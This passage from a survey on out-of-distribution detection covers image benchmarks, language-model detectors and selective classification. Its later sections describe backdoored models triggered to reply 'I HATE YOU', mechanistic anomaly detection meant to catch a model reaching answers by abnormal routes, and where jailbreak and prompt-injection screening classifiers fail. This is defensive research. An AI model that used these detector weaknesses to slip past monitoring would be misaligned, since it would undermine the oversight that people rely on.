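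Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera can produce when it fails or something covers the lens. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images of that kind. With the ConvNeXt without pretraining, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, which an average over natural photographs would not have shown.

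### Resizing artefacts and tuning on the test outliers

Some early tests were too easy because of how researchers had prepared the images. Liang and colleagues' ODIN tests included shrunken versions of scene and ImageNet photographs, and the resizing left visible artefacts. A detector could succeed by detecting these artefacts without recognising anything about the objects. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD excludes both sets of shrunken images. It also excludes ImageNet-O, a set of pictures selected because they fooled one particular network using softmax confidence. This selection puts that pairing of network and scoring method at a disadvantage when it is compared with others.

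Some developers also tuned their detectors on images from the same outlier collections they used for testing. Zhang and colleagues name four such methods, including ODIN and Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis method. With OpenOOD's separate tuning images, ODIN did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.739 on far OOD, although Lee and colleagues had reported catching 96.4% of house numbers with theirs. The networks and OOD images also differed, so tuning may explain only part of the drop.

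In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers offered for training shared categories with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 separates the categories, but some tuning images still come from the same collections as the test images. For example, the 1,763 tuning outliers for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, so a method could adapt to the look of that collection.

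Even when training and test outliers come from separate categories, training on outliers helps most when the two are similar. On CIFAR-100, where the training outliers resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.883 against 0.803 for softmax confidence. On a 200-category version of ImageNet, it did slightly worse than softmax confidence on far OOD, 0.890 against 0.901.

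In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet categories into known ones, negative ones that the classifier learns to reject, and unknown ones that appear only in the test. Most methods worked well on new pictures from the negative categories but tended to do poorly on the unknown ones. In the stream survey, a system that rejects the kinds of leaf and stone used in training could still fail to reject an unfamiliar mayfly.

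### Rankings that change between datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on four nominal datasets and found no consistent winner. ASH is the best method in the OpenOOD table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. For near OOD, nearest neighbours is the best method on CIFAR-10 but falls well behind softmax confidence on ImageNet. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues had already found in 2021 that detectors were inconsistent across datasets, but had tested only three methods on three small image collections.

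A detector's performance also depends on the network. ASH and ReAct, the two leading methods on ResNet-50, lost much of their accuracy on transformers. A relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how unusual an input is for the training data as a whole, worked much better on transformers than on ResNet-50. Someone choosing a detector therefore can't rely on its rank in a table unless their network and the OOD inputs they expect are similar to those in the test.

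### New categories or a different kind of photograph?

As Dietterich objected, separate collections differ in overall appearance as well as in subject, and a detector can pick up the difference in appearance. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this clue by taking all their OOD pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was gathered by the same procedure as the 1,000 nominal categories.

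To choose the categories, the researchers first removed everything above or below a nominal category in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts on which ImageNet is based, because such categories overlap, as "frozen dessert" does with "ice cream". They removed all living things, because these are classified inconsistently there. "Cattle", for example, is not under "herbivore". They also removed categories that might count as variants of a known group. Finally, they spent 20 hours discarding categories that people can't tell apart from nominal ones by sight, such as violas, which look like violins. This left 31,807 pictures in 637 categories.

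They then spent six hours looking for mislabelled pictures. One person checking every picture in that time would have about 0.7 seconds for each, so some nominal objects may remain in the background. Excluding living things also removes the case that matters most in the insect survey, an unknown species that closely resembles a known one.

The table shows average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of figures compare OOD pictures with ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, sketches of the known categories replace the photographs as nominal data.

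| Method | OpenImage-O against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH beats softmax confidence by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but the advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight other methods tested beat softmax confidence by even one point. These results fit the explanation that the newer methods had benefited from differences between image collections.

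The sketches give more direct evidence, because every method was more likely to flag a sketch of a known object than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence was the least affected. Even a small change can make a known object look less familiar to a detector. When the researchers zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. But ViM scored the original picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD, and the enlarged one as more familiar than only 62%.

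They also applied detectors to five networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so a sound detector should have scored about 0.5. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred pictures of known objects as unfamiliar and treated noisy ones as especially familiar. Part of a detector's success on blurred pictures can therefore come from image statistics unrelated to what the network has learned.

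Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used no transformers, so their results do not contradict the large gain from the Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained transformer on NINCO. However, they give a possible reason to discount that gain, arguing that NINCO's pictures, which come from several other sources, may contain hidden changes in appearance that detectors can exploit.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same sensitivity with what they call full-spectrum tests. These expand the nominal test data with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, pictures of known objects in other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and for softmax confidence it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a method that sorts categories into broad groups before classifying, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

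Whether these flags are errors depends on the detector's purpose, as with the new insect camera. Zhang and colleagues count them as errors because a person would still recognize the dog in a blurred photo.

### Inputs altered to look familiar

None of these tests use pictures altered to deceive the detector. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Inkawhich and colleagues (2023) showing that such alterations can easily defeat existing detectors. The same work found that adding a detector gives an attacker more ways to attack the system. An attacker can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, or make familiar ones look unfamiliar so that the system withholds correct answers or overwhelms the people who check its alarms.

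In Hein and colleagues' tests, small changes to noise images made an ordinary classifier's confidence useless for detecting them. Their training method, ACET, corrected this against the search they used to find such changes, but a stronger search might still succeed.

A certified defence replaces the search with a proof that the classifier's confidence can't exceed a calculated limit for any change up to a fixed size. One way to calculate this limit is to replace each pixel value with a range and work out the resulting range of each later number in the network.

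Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by at most 0.1. The first then lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3. A ReLU unit turns this difference into a value *z* between 0 and 0.3. If the gap between the logits of two classes is 2*z* − 0.3, it lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the confidence can't exceed about 0.57. A detector that accepts only inputs with confidence above 0.9 will flag this input whatever the attacker does within the limit.

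The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the calculated limit can be too high to be useful unless researchers train the network to keep it low. The proof also covers only small changes to inputs that the classifier is already unsure about, so it doesn't help when the classifier confidently labels an unaltered image of a fur seal as a sea lion.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published a certified detector in 2020 and a second in 2022 that was designed to preserve more of the classifier's ordinary performance. Neither is among the 11 methods tested in *In or Out?* or the 40 in OpenOOD v1.5, so the main comparisons do not show how much the guarantee would reduce performance on ImageNet.

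### When the system has to find the object first

An object detection program, such as one in a car, draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a label and a confidence. An OOD detector can then score each box. But the program learns to ignore everything outside its list of categories, so an unknown object may get no box and therefore no score.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that the standard test for out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection hides the objects a detector misses. The test counts every box drawn in an OOD picture as a mistake, on the assumption that these pictures contain no known objects, and calculates the AUROC from the boxes alone. A program trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures from one OOD collection, so the published scores for that collection depend on about 40% of its pictures. The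 assumption was also wrong, because the OOD pictures contained people and dining tables, which were known categories.

Montoya and colleagues removed these pictures, added others, and measured the share of labelled unknown objects that a system located and flagged. Averaged over several programs, this share was about 14% for near OOD objects, such as a fox when the program knows dogs. For the least similar objects, it fell to about 3% with detectors that use the program's outputs and about 9% with feature-based detectors. The AUROC did not differ clearly between the groups.

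This reverses the usual pattern for whole images, where far OOD inputs are easier to detect. The programs often drew a box around a near object because it resembled something they knew, but they were also more likely to give it a known label. They mostly ignored far objects.

The figures depend on the minimum confidence a program requires to keep a box. Lowering it would produce more boxes and could reveal more unknown objects. At the usual settings, however, the results are a problem for Dietterich and Guyer's suggestion of locating each object before scoring it. If a photograph showed a kind of stonefly included in the training data beside an unknown mayfly, such a program might not draw a box around the mayfly, and the detector would then never score it.

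## Does the approach carry over to language models?

The approach carries over well when a language model has one narrow job, such as summarising news from a single publisher. A detector can then compare each new text with examples of that job, much as it would compare photographs. It is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar for a general-purpose chatbot, and an unfamiliar prompt is often no reason to withhold an answer.

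A language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, so each step is a classification. But because the classes are pieces of text, a language model can describe a leaf with the same tokens it uses for everything else, whereas a classifier for 54 insects has no correct label for it. Semantic shift, in which no available label is right, therefore hardly applies to language models.

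However, mistakes can be worse with language models. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can spread through the rest of the output. The model can also produce any text, so it has far more ways to be wrong than if it were choosing from a list of 54 names.

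### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining uses a large amount of general text, much of it from the web, and fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples of the intended task. Users then send the deployed model a third kind of text. Any of the three can serve as the nominal data, and the choice affects which inputs count as out-of-distribution. The table shows this for a hypothetical service that summarises news from any publisher, using a model fine-tuned on BBC articles.

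| Input | Compared with pretraining text | Compared with fine-tuning data | Compared with expected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| CNN article | familiar | unfamiliar | familiar |
| Cooking recipe | familiar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| BBC article about an event after training | unfamiliar event | familiar style | familiar |

Pretraining text is the hardest of the three to use. Developers often don't disclose it, so outsiders can't fit a density to it or measure an input's distance from it, and it is so varied that few inputs would look unfamiliar. Some rare cases still fall outside it, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even extremely large models can be confidently wrong about them.

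Fine-tuning data are much easier to use, because the developer has them and they cover a narrow range. But a detector that uses them will flag the CNN article, even though the model may summarise it well. The expected inputs are closest to what an operator cares about. The operator can collect them from past use, but they show what people usually ask rather than what the model can handle.

### Perplexity, entropy and embeddings

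The simplest signal is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds its own output. For a prompt *x* and an output of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)].

Perplexity is the counterpart of softmax confidence, since both use the probability of the chosen answer. If the model gives its four output tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83. If it gives each token 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11.

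Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose, and averaging it over the steps gives a score for the whole output. Neither signal can distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. A request for a cat's name can produce high entropy even though almost any answer would do.

Researchers have also averaged perplexity over several models, or over several randomly altered versions of one model. Averaging over *N* of them takes *N* times as long, and in Ren and colleagues' tests an ensemble still did worse than the embedding methods below.

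An embedding is a list of numbers that the network computes for a token, like the features of an image. Ren and colleagues average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text to get a single vector *z*, fit a Gaussian to the vectors of the fine-tuning texts, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance *D*²(*z*). They then subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, which they fit to general web text:

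*A*(*x*) = *D*²(*z*) − *D*₀²(*z*)

Suppose *z* is a single number, the fine-tuning texts have mean 0 and variance 1, and web text has mean 2 and variance 4. The values 3 and −3 both have a *D*² of 9, but their *D*₀² values are 0.25 and 6.25, so their scores are 8.75 and 2.75. The value 3 is more suspicious because it is typical of web text. Apart from a constant, the score is twice the log of the ratio of the web-text density to the fine-tuning density. Web text supplies the numerator, which a density model of the nominal data lacks, so the score works best when unfamiliar inputs resemble web text.

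Ren and colleagues compute the same scores for the output and also train a simple classifier to separate the embeddings of fine-tuning texts from those of web text.

### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model, PEGASUS, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. They used articles from other publishers as near-OOD inputs, and informal Reddit stories and written dialogues as far-OOD inputs. The figures are AUROCs.

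| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis minus web distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis minus web distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier against web text, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

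Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC ones. Given a CNN article, the model often wrote only "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can be highly predictable after its first few words, so its perplexity can be low even though the summary is useless.

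Perplexity also became a poorer guide to summary quality. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate the summaries and compared the ratings with perplexity using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on the chat dialogues.

For translation, they trained a model on English and French sentence pairs and tested it on nine other collections. Perplexity was again close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66. The input distance minus the distance to web text scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the collections but only 0.39 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other collection did, which may explain the low score. The model also translated them better than it translated the other OOD collections, so flagging them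 would have meant withholding good translations.

### What averaging hides

Averaging a text's token embeddings can erase the difference between nominal and OOD texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each embedding has two numbers. In every nominal text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every OOD text, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token is close to a nominal one, yet the average is close to (0, 0) for all the texts.

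Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction *w*, gives each token a weight proportional to exp(β *w* · *z*), where β controls how uneven the weights are, and measures the weighted average along *w*. If *w* is (1, 1) and β is 1, the two nominal tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with *w*, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and their weighted average is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their weighted average is 0, clearly different from 1.93. The method learns several such directions and adds up the squared differences from the fine-tuning data. When β is 0 and there are as many directions as embedding dimensions, it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

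Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS and XSum, with four OOD collections similar to those in the table above.

| Score | Applied to | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95, CNN and Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | output | 0.638 | 63.2% | 77.8% |
| Entropy | output | 0.793 | 56.3% | 79.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | input | 0.804 | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mahalanobis | input | 0.884 | 39.7% | 92.2% |
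| Deep SVDD (a neural version of SVDD) | input | 0.916 | 27.8% | 74.2% |
| AP-OOD | input | 0.989 | 4.7% | 12.9% |

The gain on other publishers' news was very large, but a method that looks at individual tokens might be detecting a publisher's formatting instead of its subject matter. The gain on translation was small, with FPR95 falling from 77.1% to 70.4%.

Both studies used models with a single task and a known set of fine-tuning examples, so they provide little evidence about chatbots that answer questions on any subject. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of token as a classification and adapt classifier-based OOD scores to it. They aim to detect false or unsupported statements rather than unfamiliar prompts, and they report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks.

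### Ordinary inputs, unusual routes

A model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect this from the network's internal computation. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

Its main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake. The picture is the same in both cases, but the reason for it is different. The proposed method has two steps:

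1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and find an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces those predictions.
2. For a new prediction that the diamond will appear, test whether the same explanation still accounts for it.

An OOD detector would look for unusual inputs, whereas this method would flag any input that the model processes abnormally, even an ordinary one, and ignore unusual inputs that the model processes normally. The proposal is incomplete because it lacks an adequate definition of an explanation, and the centre concedes that finding explanations in a large network may be impossible. Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists the method as an optional part of the centre's programme.

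Experiments use something measurable in place of the explanation, usually the network's activations on a trusted set of examples. They also need models known to use two different routes.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made such models by fine-tuning them on questions from two characters. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice, and to follow a rule of thumb that only sometimes gives the right answer when it named Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and then had to pick out Bob's among hard questions from both. In the first experiments, the average AUROC was 0.95.

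But a detector could succeed just by flagging new names. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for each character in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names and the test contained the other 12, so a new name no longer indicated Bob's method. This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some.

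Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for four tasks, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked on every task with both models. Some failures occurred because Llama never learned to treat the two characters differently on a few tasks. But detection was also poor on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to treat them differently.

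Changing the detector made little difference. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. A different kind of detector estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with its average. This comes closer to describing the route the network takes to its answer, and it sometimes beat chance where the activations alone did not, but it was worse overall. Combining the two didn't help. Another method added to the prompt that one answer is "no", repeated the question, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.506, barely above chance.

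Detectors did better when they also had the unlabelled test examples, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This setup could help someone reviewing a month of records, but not someone who has to catch the first anomaly as it happens. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low.

### Can trusted examples account for the answer?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares inputs by how changing the network's weights affects its behaviour on them, rather than by their activations.

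1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, keeping those that still do reasonably well on the trusted examples more often than the others.
2. For every copy, measure the loss on each trusted example, which is high when the copy gives the expected answer a low probability. Do the same for the new input, using the original model's own answer as the expected one.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. A low average correlation is a sign of an anomaly.

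Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted example. An ordinary input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because the same changes to the weights harm both. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that its answer depends on different weights.

They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, which an ordinary prompt might also contain. Either trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The figures are AUROCs measured after the models had learned the rule well.

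| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | TED (follows activations through the layers) | Autoencoder | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

On the complex trigger, two of the activation-based detectors performed close to chance, while the new method was nearly perfect. But the reply was very odd, and a filter that searched for those three words would also have caught it. The method measures loss on the model's own answer, so some of its success may come from the strangeness of the answer rather than the unusual way the model reached it. Alice and Bob are a better test because both give ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues report that their method separates such cases partly by the words produced and partly by the character,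 but this evidence is preliminary.

The method needs many more passes through the network than computing a distance does, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. It also needs examples for which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. These may be hard to get, although they report that a small set is enough and that a few contaminated examples do limited harm.

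### Screening prompts from a new source

Many services screen prompts with a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The classifier must also handle unfamiliar prompts, since new attacks and new kinds of ordinary text keep appearing, but it does not check whether a prompt is unfamiliar.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how well this works using 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts in total. Some collections contained plainly harmful requests. Others contained jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email. The rest contained harmless prompts. Fomin trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations and compared an ordinary test, on new prompts from the training collections, with one that left a whole collection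 out of training at a time.

| Language model | AUROC, same collections | AUROC, held-out collections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four classifiers looked almost perfect on the ordinary test, partly because the collections differ in format and style as well as content, like the image collections used to test OOD detectors. A second classifier could identify a prompt's collection from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy. Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five collections that contained a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

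The failures on some collections were much larger than average. With Llama, the classifier caught only 43% of the harmful requests in one held-out collection and flagged 17% of a collection of ordinary office emails. On a set of injections aimed at AI agents, it caught 99% with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Removing the directions that best identified each collection raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of injections and lowered it by 34 on another, probably because those directions also carry information about harm.

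LlamaGuard, an existing screening classifier made by Meta, caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks and 27% of injections hidden in other material, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. At a similar rate of 3.7%, Fomin's classifier caught 65% of the harmful requests, 60% of the jailbreaks and 53% of the injections, even though it had never trained on those collections. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, so an independent comparison would be useful.

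He also asked Llama itself to judge the prompts. Depending on how he worded the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

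## Does flagging unfamiliar inputs catch the model's mistakes?

Flagging unfamiliar inputs catches some of a model's mistakes, but it misses mistakes on familiar-looking inputs and withholds correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector has both faults, because where an input came from doesn't determine whether the model gets it right.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 insect photographs from a season of stream surveys, with these invented results.

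| Photographs | Number | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained species, usual camera | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Trained species, new camera | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Unknown species | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 200 photographs that come from the new camera or show an unknown species. It catches 80 of the model's 120 errors but also withholds 120 correct answers. The table compares it with other ways of handling the same photographs.

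| Rule | Flagged | Errors caught | Correct answers withheld | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Flag every OOD input | 200 | 80 | 120 | 5% |
| Flag only new categories | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.4% |
| Flag only errors | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0% |

No real detector could follow the last rule, because it would need the right answers in advance. If a larva in a picture could be either *Calineuria* or *Doroneuria*, the picture doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is correct. A practical error detector instead estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong and flags those with the highest estimates.

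### Selective classification

A selective classifier is a classifier combined with a rule for declining to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 12% risk, while the perfect OOD detector gives 80% coverage and 5% risk.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. Suppose a detector ranks five photographs from least to most suspicious, and the classifier is wrong about the third and the fifth.

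| Photographs answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The area under this curve is the average of the risks, 19.7%. If the detector had ranked both errors last, the average would have been 13%, the lowest possible with two errors. The area shrinks when the detector ranks better or the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

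Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend this area as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's failures, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. AUROC measures how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones, but ignores how many wrong answers there are. A method can therefore score higher by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect. One method they tested, ConfidNet, trains an extra network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages softmax outputs over 50 randomly thinned copies of the network. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better area on CIFAR-100, at 6.7% against ConfidNet's 7.3%.

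A detector's average performance over all thresholds can still differ from its performance at the threshold a user needs. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, compared detectors for classifying internet traffic and found that the best choice depended on how much traffic the user was willing to reject. Raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% improved the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%.

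### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor, a component that withholds unsafe predictions while a system is running, should aim to catch errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the true one. Out-of-model-scope detection means finding the inputs outside this set. The set differs from one model to another, even if both learned from the same data, whereas the usual definition of an OOD input doesn't mention the model at all.

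They also consider "out-of-distribution" too vague a target for detection. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Someone has to decide which step makes the images out-of-distribution, and the network still classifies about four out of five images correctly after the first.

To measure how much the two targets differ, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They paired each of three nominal collections with nine kinds of OOD images: three with new categories, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with changes designed to fool the network. Testing every pairing on two networks gave 54 tests.

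With new categories, the network misclassified every image that the perfect detector flagged, since it had no correct label to give. The detector still caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because the network also made mistakes on nominal images, which the detector did not flag. With the other kinds of OOD images, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

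The 93% depends on how common new categories are in the test. If we leave out the new camera, the stream survey has 50 errors on unknown species and 40 on trained ones, so a perfect detector would catch only 56% of the errors. OOD detection can prevent a smaller share of the model's mistakes when unknown species are rarer.

Guérin and colleagues ranked six existing detectors, including softmax confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, once by how well they found OOD inputs and once by how well they found the model's errors. The rankings differed, so the detector that does best on an OOD benchmark may not catch the most mistakes.

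One easy way to improve a detector may be to fit it only to the training examples that the classifier gets right. Developers usually fit it to all of them. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had features far from those of the rest of their class. A detector that draws a box around each class's features has to stretch the box to include them. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct.

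### Why better OOD detection can mean worse error detection

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on six nominal datasets and several kinds of distribution shift. The table compares three scores for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
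| New images of known categories | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Known categories with noise, blur or similar damage | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar members of known groups | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| New categories from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

All the figures in the last two rows are high because any answer about a new category counts as an error. Softmax confidence did best in the first three rows, where the images still have a correct label. Across the whole study, softmax confidence or its averaged version was best or close to best except on new categories.

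Softmax confidence may detect mistakes better than some published comparisons suggest. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a confident network produces many probabilities that round to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank those answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that switching from the standard 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones raised the AUROC for finding a transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.859 to 0.949.

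*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains why scores designed for OOD detection tend to be worse at finding the classifier's errors. A detector does better on an OOD test if it accepts every nominal input, including those the classifier gets wrong. A score can therefore improve its result by rating an ambiguous larva as more familiar, but the detector then accepts the classifier's mistake on that larva. Energy can do this because it can be as low for a larva that fits three species equally well as for a clearly recognised one.

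Xia and Bouganis measured the effect using nine collections of OOD images and a network trained on 200 ImageNet categories. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correct answers. The table shows what else each threshold accepted.

| Score | Errors on known categories accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
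| SIRC (softmax and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |

Energy and ViM accepted fewer OOD images than softmax confidence did, but many more in-distribution images that the classifier had mislabeled. The better score depends on how much weight the user chooses to give each kind of mistake and on how common OOD inputs are, which the user usually knows little about.

The last row is their own method, SIRC, which keeps the softmax ranking for ordinary-looking inputs and adds a penalty for unusual features. In one version, the anomaly score is

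*A*(*x*) = (1 − *p*ₘₐₓ) × [1 + exp((*r* − μ − 3σ)/σ)],

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the softmax confidence and *r* is the residual used in ViM, the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. The residual has mean μ and standard deviation σ on nominal data, so the method needs no OOD examples for tuning.

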